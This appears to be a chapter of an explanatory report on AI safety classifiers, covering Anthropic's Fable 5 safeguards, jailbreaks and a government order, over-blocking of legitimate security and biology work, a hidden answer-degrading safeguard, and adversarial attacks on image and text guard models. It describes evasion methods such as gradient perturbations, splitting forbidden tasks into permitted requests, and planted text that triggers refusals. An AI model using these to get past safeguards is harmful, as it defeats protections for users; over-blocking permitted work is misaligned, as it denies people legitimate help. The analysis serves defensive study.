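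Human testers made more progress. Within a few hours, UK AISI found a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for tasks with several steps, but UK AISI could not reliably get Fable through a long task before launch. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. However, participants attacked Opus 4.8 protected by similar classifiers, and they couldn't rewind after a block or use highly automated tools. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

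When a user's request triggers a classifier in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified of the switch. Developers who use the model through its API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. A false alarm that would be a minor annoyance in one product can therefore break a feature in another.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers all blocks, correct or mistaken, and doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through. It also can't be compared with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged, because a session can contain many exchanges and is counted if even one is flagged.

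### The safety margin

Anthropic knew that many of these blocks would hit harmless requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

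The margin is meant to catch harmful requests that the classifier slightly underrates, and to limit the damage from jailbreaks. Anthropic explains it with diagrams, but a simple model makes the second purpose easier to see. Suppose the policy needs to block every request that scores above h, and the operator sets the actual threshold lower, at t. The margin is

m = h − t.

Now suppose an attack lowers every score by d. A request that would normally score s gets through if s − d ≤ t, which is the same as

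s ≤ h − m + d.

If an attack lowers scores by d, and d is no larger than m, every request it lets through would normally have scored h or less. For example, with h = 0.6 and t = 0.2, an attack that lowers scores by 0.3 lets through requests that would normally score up to 0.5. These are inside the margin, so the attacker has beaten the classifier without getting anything the policy needed to stop. An attack that lowers scores by 0.7 lets through requests that would normally score up to 0.9, which is above h.

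On this basis, Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two lesser kinds. A minor jailbreak reaches only the margin, or sometimes ambiguous content just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. At the end of June, Anthropic regarded every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

The model is based on the assumptions that the classifier ranks requests correctly and that an attack moves all scores by about the same amount, but either may be wrong. If a classifier can't read a cipher, it may give a very dangerous request the same low score as a greeting, and a wider margin will hardly help. The margin therefore protects less against attacks that hide what a request is about than against attacks that make it look somewhat safer.

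The burden falls on everyone whose harmless requests score between t and h. In cybersecurity, those people are mostly defenders, because their daily work uses the same words and often the same code as an attack.

### False alarms, and a safeguard that users couldn't see

Complaints began almost immediately. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable had sent his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to the weaker model. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) collected similar reports. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, found that Fable refused anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, thought it was reacting to keywords.

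These anecdotes don't give a false-alarm rate. But Anthropic later listed incident response and security news among the uses the classifiers are not meant to block, so these blocks were mistakes by the company's own standard. They are also consistent with the launch figure. If security specialists accounted for 4% of sessions and Fable flagged all of those sessions, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

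The harshest criticism was about a different safeguard, which limited Fable's help with building frontier language models. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose safety measures might be weaker than its own. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread quoted the card's original wording, which said that interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness on such requests "will not be visible to the user". Users would be notified if Fable flagged a question about hacking, but not if it flagged one about training a large model.

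According to Bai, Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the restriction unacceptable, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it secret sabotage. Jeremy Howard of the nonprofit Fast AI objected that it would widen the gap in power between people inside the leading companies and everyone else.

Anthropic conceded within two days. According to its 11 June changelog entry, the safeguard now sends flagged requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do.

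Hidden enforcement has a security advantage. Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded against Anthropic's earlier classifiers using only whether the system blocked each attempt. If the system quietly gives a worse answer instead, an attacker can't easily tell whether the classifier fired or the model just did badly, and needs more attempts or an independent way to check the answer. If the developer makes the intervention visible, the classifier may need a wider safety margin to be equally hard to break, which means more false alarms.

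But a hidden false alarm does more damage than a visible one. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, complain or use another model. Without a notice, the user may trust a bad answer, and a researcher could even publish a result that the intervention had distorted. The developer also misses complaints that would have helped it find the classifier's mistakes. A larger number of visible false alarms may therefore be more tolerable than a smaller number of hidden ones.

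### The bypass and the order

The day after that change, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States.

A user's nationality, like a tester's authorisation, doesn't appear in the text of a request. The order was aimed at only some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

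According to Anthropic, the order followed a report that Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The report was separate from a jailbreak that an AI hacker claimed shortly after the launch, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

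Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. This is good evidence that the company fixed the reported problem, but weaker evidence that Fable became harder to jailbreak in general. Anthropic trained the classifier on the behaviour in the report and the figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop the different techniques that an attacker who knows about the fix would try.

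Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how many more. Without that number, a reader can't tell from the 99% figure whether the new classifier separates harmful from harmless requests better than the old one did or simply blocks more of both.

Anthropic also promised to notify the government promptly of significant jailbreaks and to give it earlier access to its models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a release.

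### What the classifiers are meant to block

Whether the Amazon technique was serious depends on what it got past the classifier. In July, Anthropic published a detailed list that divides cybersecurity work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, taking stolen data | Block |
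| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block for general users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow in principle, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, incident response, education | Allow, apart from false alarms |

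The prohibited category includes some work that defenders regularly do, such as practising how to evade security software. Anthropic blocks this work anyway because it thinks attackers gain much more from it than defenders do.

Authorisation matters most in the high-risk category. Anthropic says legitimate work there differs from harmful work in who is doing it and what authorisation they have, which a classifier can't determine from the exchange.

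The underlying model is also unreliable at judging users' claims of permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic therefore blocks high-risk work for everyone and checks identity separately. Only selected partners had access to Mythos 5 at launch. Anthropic has since been widening access for defenders, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces plans to expand the Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions.

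This arrangement makes false alarms harder to define, because Fable can block a legitimate user even when the classifier is right. If Fable blocks a hired tester who asks for an exploit, the classifier has labelled the request correctly under the policy, so better training can't prevent the block. Better training might prevent Fable from blocking a programmer who is fixing an ordinary bug, because that block is a classifier mistake.

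Whether a flaw is high-risk or low-risk also depends on what other models can do. Helping someone find a flaw counts as high-risk if few available tools could have found it, and as low-risk once many can. The correct label for the same answer can therefore change from one month to the next, so Anthropic has to keep track of its competitors' models to know what its classifier should block.

### How serious was the bypass?

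Anthropic argues that the Amazon technique gave users nothing dangerous. Several other models it tested, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. In its view, the technique unlocked only routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

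If those tests are right, the answers in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already get. Withdrawing Fable would then have done little to keep that information from them, while defenders lost a useful model for more than two weeks.

The Commerce Department treated the matter as a national security issue, and there are reasonable arguments for caution. The most important is that a technique that gets a model to find easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and testing it only on easy flaws wouldn't show this. A better test would be to use the same technique to look for flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

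Anthropic's statements also gave officials cause for concern. The company described the underlying model as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and UK AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, officials would have found it hard to rule out that Amazon's technique could be extended.

The later evidence favours Anthropic. The company reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in reporting this judgement, but the researchers belong to the department that issued the order.

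Anthropic also moved towards allowing what it had just blocked. It said that from September, Fable 5.1 would let anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. The model would still block searches in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. If Amazon's researchers gave Fable source code, much of the behaviour that led to the June order was permitted by September.

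Calling a jailbreak minor because it reached only the margin is still a problem, because the developer decides where the margin ends. Anthropic published its detailed categories only after the dispute. An outside judge needs to know in advance which content the classifier must block and which it blocks only as a precaution. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss almost any borderline bypass as minor after the fact.

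### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System does this for ordinary software flaws, which helps companies decide what to fix first. In July, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before.

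An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already give the attacker as much | Output at expert level, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second attempt |
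| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level, which they can then raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another known one.

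If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, the assessor stops and rates it CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Low-quality output also lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists a hundred possible flaws and only a few are real, the attacker still needs an expert to sort them.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In its example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and gets it to find the flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today, the capability gain would be zero and the rating CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

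By this logic the Amazon bypass would probably rate CJS-0 too, if weaker models could do everything in the report. But two jailbreaks can look identical when demonstrated only on well-known flaws, even if one would also work on flaws nobody has found. Both would score zero for capability gain unless the assessor tested them further or used the discretion to raise the level. A careful version of the scale would require a test on hard examples before anyone could assign a zero.

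Because the scale compares jailbreaks with tools that are already available, jailbreaks of other models get a lower severity rating every time a developer releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, even though attackers are better off overall. The comparison is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would be a poor way for a government to measure how much danger AI systems pose together.

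The scale also doesn't measure how much harmless work a fix blocks. It rates only the harm from what a jailbreak lets through. In the Fable case, the technique may have deserved the lowest rating, but the response to it cut off every user's access for more than two weeks and then gave programmers more false alarms. Developers and officials would need to weigh both kinds of harm to decide whether a fix is worth making.

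### Fewer blocks, or fewer errors?

After June, Anthropic loosened its classifiers in stages. The published results sound alike but support different conclusions:

| Change | Result for users | Evidence about misses |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026, Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate |
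| September 2026, Fable 5.1 | Significantly fewer blocks on defensive coding | Separate tests on harmful examples and against an automated attacker |
| November 2026, Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before |

A fall in the number of blocked requests is weak evidence about how many malicious requests a classifier misses, because malicious requests are so rare. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests, 20 of them malicious. If a new version blocks 450, including all 20 malicious ones, total blocks fall by 55%. If it blocks the same number of harmless requests but only 10 of the malicious ones, total blocks fall by 56%. The operator would hardly notice the difference, but in the second case ten malicious requests get through that the old version would have blocked.

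Blocks can also fall because the policy has changed, or because users who were tired of being blocked have stopped asking.

#### Biology in August

At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. In August, it rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out more harmless uses and retrained it on new examples. It then measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products. The changes helped most with questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons.

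The original rule had covered nearly the whole subject, so most of the blocks that disappeared were probably on harmless questions, and the change very likely reduced false alarms. The 85% figure counts fallbacks, though, and is not a measured false-alarm rate. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and professional biologists still couldn't use Fable for much of their research.

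#### Fable 5.1 in September

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions for Fable 5.1, and roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users. Part of the cybersecurity reduction came from the new permission to search source code, which would reduce blocks even if the classifier were no more accurate than before.

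The system card for Fable 5.1 contains better evidence, because Anthropic tested the two kinds of error separately. To measure false alarms, it took cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, which included tasks such as secure coding and fixing known flaws. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. The classifiers were never supposed to block such tasks, so the drop suggests fewer mistakes.

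In tests for misses, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the examples in a set of harmful exchanges and resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's did. Together, these results are the strongest evidence in the episode that Anthropic reduced false alarms without much increasing misses. The main weaknesses are that Anthropic ran the tests itself and that a language model, which could have made mistakes, decided which sessions were defensive.

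Outside testers also found a way around the classifiers that better labels might not prevent. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In ten cases, its testers split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a fix and a test for the fix, without telling Fable what the requests were for. Six of these attempts failed. The other four produced working exploits, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

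In those four cases, the classifiers may have judged each request correctly. The harm lay in the finished exploit, which also depended on the weaker model's work. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results without Fable's help, which would make the finding less worrying for now.

#### Fable 5.2 in November

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, and about 55% fewer blocks overall. If nearly all the blocks were on these two subjects, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were on cybersecurity.

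Those percentages are based on counts of blocks during early testing in three of Anthropic's products. Users were clearly interrupted less often. Because few users are malicious, most of the avoided blocks would probably have been on harmless requests, but the figures can't show whether the classifiers also missed more attacks. On that point, readers have to rely on Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are as robust as before.

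Fable 5.2 still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply to the company's verification programmes for adjusted safeguards.

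## Image classifiers, and attacks that make safe content look forbidden

Many of the blocks that annoyed Fable's users were accidents. An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately, by altering a harmless picture so slightly that people may not notice. Even without an attack, image classifiers make many mistakes, particularly on AI-generated pictures.

### The filter that came with Stable Diffusion

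Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, came out in 2022 with a filter that checked each picture before the user saw it. Its developers hardly documented the filter, so in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code what it did.

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings. The filter computes the embedding u of a new picture and compares it with the stored embedding v of each of 17 forbidden concepts:

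cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

This cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The filter blocks the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, which lies between 0.18 and 0.22. If the picture resembles any of three further concepts, all describing children, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. For example, a picture whose similarity to a concept is 0.185, against a threshold of 0.19, would normally get through, but the filter would block it if it also resembled one of those three.

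The developers published the embeddings without the words behind them, to spare users the explicit language. Rando and colleagues found exact matches for 15 of the 17 words by running long word lists through CLIP and comparing the embeddings. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, so the filter let violent and gory pictures through.

It also missed sexual content in pictures with many other things in them, because an embedding summarises the whole picture. One crowded scene got through about half the time.

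Some of the filter's false alarms depended on who was pictured. When Rando and colleagues asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts, and an operator who looked only at the overall false-alarm rate would miss this.

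### Photographs and generated pictures

Many image classifiers were trained on photographs, but generated pictures often differ from photographs in style, noise and layout. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by running eight classifiers on about 10,000 pictures they had labelled, half from the web and half from a gallery of generated pictures. The table gives F1 scores for six of the classifiers on sexual content.

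| Classifier | Photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| NSFW Detector | 78.3 | 67.8 |
| NudeNet | 65.0 | 59.6 |
| MultiHeaded | 69.2 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4V | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA | 67.4 | 86.6 |

NSFW Detector and NudeNet, which were trained only on photographs, did worse on generated pictures, while MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated pictures, did better on them. Training data doesn't explain everything, because LLaVA, a general-purpose model not tuned for this task, also did much better on generated pictures.

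Qu and colleagues noticed that the classifiers often missed nudity or violence in painterly images and in grids of smaller pictures. To check whether these features caused the misses, they took violent and sexual photographs the classifiers had labelled correctly and turned them into paintings or grids. Accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger and the grid larger. The test used only 17 photographs and their variations, but it changed one thing at a time, which the comparison of the two collections could not do.

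The two best classifiers on hateful pictures were Q16, an older classifier built on CLIP, and GPT-4V. Q16 missed 31% of hateful pictures and flagged 17% of harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14% of hateful pictures but flagged 43% of harmless ones.

Newer commercial classifiers still miss a lot of harmful content. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared human labels for 1,500 pictures from five open models with those from OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. Each cell gives precision, then recall, at a threshold of 0.5.

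| Attribute | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2%, 30.4% | 64.7%, 70.7% | 10.0%, 20.1% |
| Violence or gore | 93.4%, 68.6% | 93.7%, 63.4% | 59.3%, 37.2% |
| Self-harm | 93.3%, 14.9% | 17.5%, 64.9% | 9.4%, 58.5% |
| Hate | 3.5%, 4.3% | 100%, 6.8% | 22.4%, 56.0% |
| Stereotypes | 5.2%, 8.2% | 0%, 0% | 9.9%, 31.7% |

OpenAI's low recall on sexual content and self-harm is largely due to its threshold. Its scores ranked harmful pictures above harmless ones very well (0.92 for sexual content and 0.95 for self-harm, where 0.5 is chance), so a lower threshold would catch many more. For stereotypes, all three systems ranked pictures no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not help. OpenAI and ShieldGemma have no category for hate or stereotypes, so the study used their highest score in any category. Their failure on this content resembles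 the gap in Stable Diffusion's list, since nobody built them to detect it.

A classifier can agree with people most of the time and still miss most of what it should catch. About 183 of the 1,500 pictures had sexual content. On the figures above, OpenAI's service missed about 127 of them and raised about one false alarm, so it labeled roughly 91% of all the pictures correctly. A study that reports only agreement, such as *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), therefore doesn't show how much each classifier missed. In that study, the best of three classifiers agreed with people on 89.2% of 400 generated pictures, and Stable Diffusion's filter on 59.0%.

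### How a small change moves a score

To a classifier, a picture x is a long list of pixel values, here between 0 and 1. The classifier turns them into a logit z(x) and flags the picture if the logit is above a threshold. For a small change δ,

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + ∇z(x) · δ

The gradient ∇z(x) lists how fast the logit rises as each pixel value rises. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the logit as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the slope is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. The total rise is about

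S = ε × Σ |∂z/∂xᵢ|

If the attacker reverses every sign, the logit falls by about S instead. The attacker can therefore use the same calculation to hide a forbidden picture or make a harmless one look forbidden.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average slope is 0.001 and ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, S is about 4.7, enough to raise a logit from −2 (a probability of 12%) to 2.7 (94%). Each pixel contributes almost nothing, but the contributions add up. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the logit by about 0.01.

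The approximation gets worse as the change grows, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

Qu and colleagues tested this in both directions, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01. Random noise left at least 99.9% of the correct labels unchanged in all five conventional classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's filter, while an attack with up to 100 steps left at most 0.3% unchanged. Most of the classifiers were also easier to attack on generated pictures than on photographs, because their scores for those pictures tended to be closer to the threshold.

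LLaVA kept 71% of its correct labels on photographs and 59% on generated pictures under the same attack, but only 46% and 47% under a different one.

An attacker who only writes prompts can't set the pixels of the generated picture, so this method doesn't help them get a forbidden picture past a filter that checks it immediately. The method matters where people supply the file themselves, such as when they post a generated picture on a platform or upload one to a chatbot.

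### Pictures made to trigger a guard model

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to two text-only guard models. WildGuard blocked all 100, and Llama Guard 3 8B blocked 81. When the same words appeared inside an image, neither model blocked any of the requests, because neither can read images. A guard model that reads both images and text blocked 99 in either format. Services that accept images need such a model, but it also exposes them to attacks that alter pixels.

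Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered pixels to cause false alarms. In their scenario, an attacker publishes altered but ordinary-looking pictures of streets, rooms or objects. Someone downloads one and uploads it to an AI service with an innocent request, such as removing the background. The guard model flags the picture and the service refuses the request.

The attacker needs the guard model's weights to compute the gradient, but doesn't know what the user will ask. Earlier attacks tuned the picture on a few sample prompts, or made its internal representation resemble that of one unsafe picture. Shi and colleagues moved the representation towards those of many unsafe pictures at once and used sample prompts mainly as a check. They aimed to capture what the guard model classifies as unsafe in general, so that it would flag the picture however the user worded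 the request.

They altered 100 harmless pictures from each of two public collections and tested each picture with ten realistic requests that the attack had not used. The table shows how often the guard model wrongly flagged the altered pictures from each collection.

| Guard model | Change of up to 8/255 | Change of up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4%, 80.5% | 82.8%, 84.3% |
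| LLaVA-Guard v1.2 | 77.5%, 74.0% | 79.2%, 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard v1.2 | 80.6%, 78.4% | 85.9%, 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4%, 72.8% | 75.6%, 77.2% |

For comparison, Shi and colleagues ran an earlier method from *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024), which was designed to make the main model, rather than a guard model, refuse. With the larger change, it succeeded on 82% to 97% of the prompts it was tuned on, but only 60% to 69% of realistic requests.

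The guard models flagged at most 0.4% of the unaltered pictures, which shows that the alterations caused the flags. The low rate isn't evidence that these models rarely raise false alarms in normal use, because Shi and colleagues had kept only pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision labeled safe, and had replaced any request that set off a flag when paired with an unaltered picture.

They call the changes imperceptible, based on example pictures and a computed measure of visual difference, where 0 means identical. The smaller change scored 0.21 and the larger 0.31. A test with human viewers would be more convincing, especially for the larger change.

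An attacker could also choose which violation the classifier reports. By using unsafe pictures of a single kind, Shi and colleagues got Llama Guard 3 Vision to label harmless pictures as violent crime 80.6% of the time and as sex-related crime 79.8% of the time. The choice of category could matter more than the flag on a platform that bans people faster for some categories than for others.

#### Transfer and defences

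Images made for one guard model worked on another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models' different image encoders, the parts that turn pixels into internal representations. They point out that the low transfer rate suits an attacker who runs a competing service and doesn't want to disrupt their own. It also makes the results weak evidence about closed guard models, whose weights an outsider can't get.

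Because these attacks transfer poorly between models, an operator could partly defend against them by acting on a flag only when a second guard model with a different encoder agrees. This would remove most of these false alarms unless the attacker had both models' weights and altered each picture to fool both. But, as in a cascade, a miss by either model would let a harmful picture through, so requiring agreement is better suited to banning users than to blocking pictures.

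Shi and colleagues tested three simple defences against the smaller change on Llama Guard 3 Vision. The attack's success rate fell from 78.4% to 71.2% with JPEG compression, 67.0% with blurring and 61.4% with average smoothing. The attacker had not prepared for these defences, so even these modest gains may overstate how well they work. None of the three comes with a provable guarantee, which randomised smoothing can provide.

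### False triggers in text

This kind of attack was shown on text before images. In the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, a short insert made Llama Guard 3 flag nearly all harmless requests. Attackers who lacked the weights and could only query the system still got Llama Guard 3 to reject 85.1% of harmless requests by adding text at the end. The figure was 15.5% for GPT-4o, which refuses requests itself instead of using a separate guard model.

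Inserts made for Llama Guard 3 also worked on Llama Guard 2 in 65.8% of cases, on the first Llama Guard in 27.8%, and on GPT-4o in 0.7%. They probably worked so often on Llama Guard 2 because it and Llama Guard 3 come from similar base models. A company that privately adapts an open guard model may therefore still be exposed to attackers who have only the original.

The study tested two existing jailbreak defences. Both reduced the attack's success, but they also made the guard model unreliable on ordinary text, where it caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

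Later work moved the trigger into material that the system reads on the user's behalf. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) planted text in the documents that an assistant searches, so that it would refuse ordinary questions about chosen subjects. *From Shield to Target* (2026) slowed the guard model instead of changing its label. Planted text made guard models that reason in writing produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal, and delays in complete systems grew by up to 148 times. If the operator lets content through when the guard model runs out of time, an attacker can use the delay to evade it.

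Criminals and spies have begun to use false triggers too. The security company ESET found one in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. In a comment in the script, the attackers asked for help with a nuclear weapon, presumably so that an AI scanner would refuse and stop reading before it reached the malicious code.

JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* points out that in such cases the refusal itself is the attack, because a false alarm about weapons causes the scanner to miss the malware. The trick works mainly on poorly designed scanners. According to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), conventional methods that match known patterns or observe a program's behaviour still detect such files. A scanner that treated its own refusal as suspicious would also defeat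 the trick, just as PolicyGuard blocks a prompt when its classifier fails to answer.

### Who is harmed

The first victim of an altered picture is usually a user who did nothing wrong and can't see why the service refused the request. Rephrasing doesn't help much, because Shi and colleagues designed the attack to work whatever the user asks. A user who keeps trying gets several flags for one picture, so a rule that suspends accounts after repeated flags should count different pictures rather than attempts.

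An artist or designer who builds on an altered stock picture could have finished work removed, perhaps under a label as serious as sex-related crime. Human review is a good remedy because a person will see nothing wrong with the picture. The delay can still be harmful, though, and reviewers' time is limited.

If enough of these pictures circulate, customers leave, or a business that builds on the service switches off the guard model to stop the complaints, which also lets harmful content through. With text, one insertion in a shared template or document can affect everyone who relies on it. Services built on Claude had a similar weakness, which Anthropic had patched by May 2026. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that a string Anthropic had published for testing refusals could stop a service from answering until someone reset the conversation.

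### Does higher sensitivity make the attack easier?

An operator worried about evasion can lower the threshold t, as Anthropic did with its safety margin for Fable. Someone hiding a forbidden picture has to lower its logit to t, and succeeds if z(x) − t is less than S. Someone trying to get a harmless picture flagged has to raise its logit to t, and succeeds if t − z(x) is less than S. Lowering t therefore increases the logit change needed to hide a forbidden picture, and reduces the change needed to get a harmless one flagged by the same amount.

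In the earlier example, where S = 4.7, an attacker facing a threshold of 50% can get any harmless picture flagged if it normally scores above 0.9%, and can hide any forbidden picture that normally scores below 99.1%. At a threshold of 5%, those limits fall to 0.05% and 85%, so the attacker can hide fewer forbidden pictures but can get far more harmless ones flagged.

The argument assumes that S stays the same. It also matters little for classifiers as fragile as the five that Qu and colleagues attacked, because an attacker could change nearly every label in either direction, whatever threshold the operator set.

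The best test would run both attacks on one guard model at several thresholds. Shi and colleagues report a single operating point for each model, and the false-alarm rates on their unaltered pictures are too close to zero to show which model is more sensitive.

Results on text give some support for this. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, Granite Guardian was the most robust to disguised spelling, partly because it tended to flag any strange spelling, even in harmless prompts.

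Zhang and colleagues found that false triggers worked better on each new version of Llama Guard. With the insert at a random place in the request, the success rate rose from 53.5% on the first version to 79.6% on the second and 83.5% on the third. They conclude that developers had neglected false alarms. The trend fits the idea that sensitivity makes the attack easier, but the versions also differ in their base models and training, so the trend can't isolate the effect of sensitivity.

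The trade-off appears more directly in robots controlled by language models. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) stopped such robots by playing them short phrases that sounded like safety warnings. They tested seven defences on four models, changing only the models' instructions. Instructions that made the robots ignore more false warnings also made them respond less to real hazards.

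Operators can escape the trade-off if they reduce S instead of moving the threshold. Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA further on their labelled pictures, and its overall F1 score rose from 54.9 to 84.4. Under the attack with up to 100 steps, it kept 93% of its correct labels on a held-out part of their collection. Before this training, it had kept 59% to 71%. They report only combined results for attacks in both directions, so one direction may have improved more than the other. They also used standard attacks, and an attack designed for this model might do better.

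## Randomised smoothing: guarantees that a label survives small changes

The retrained LLaVA resisted the attacks that Qu and colleagues tried, but testing can't rule out attacks that nobody has tried. A certificate guarantees that no change to the input up to a stated size will change its label. The leading way to get one for a large classifier is randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee for images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, and later work extends it to text.

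### From a vote to a radius

Suppose a classifier f labels a picture x either "flag" or "pass". Smoothing turns f into a new classifier in four steps:

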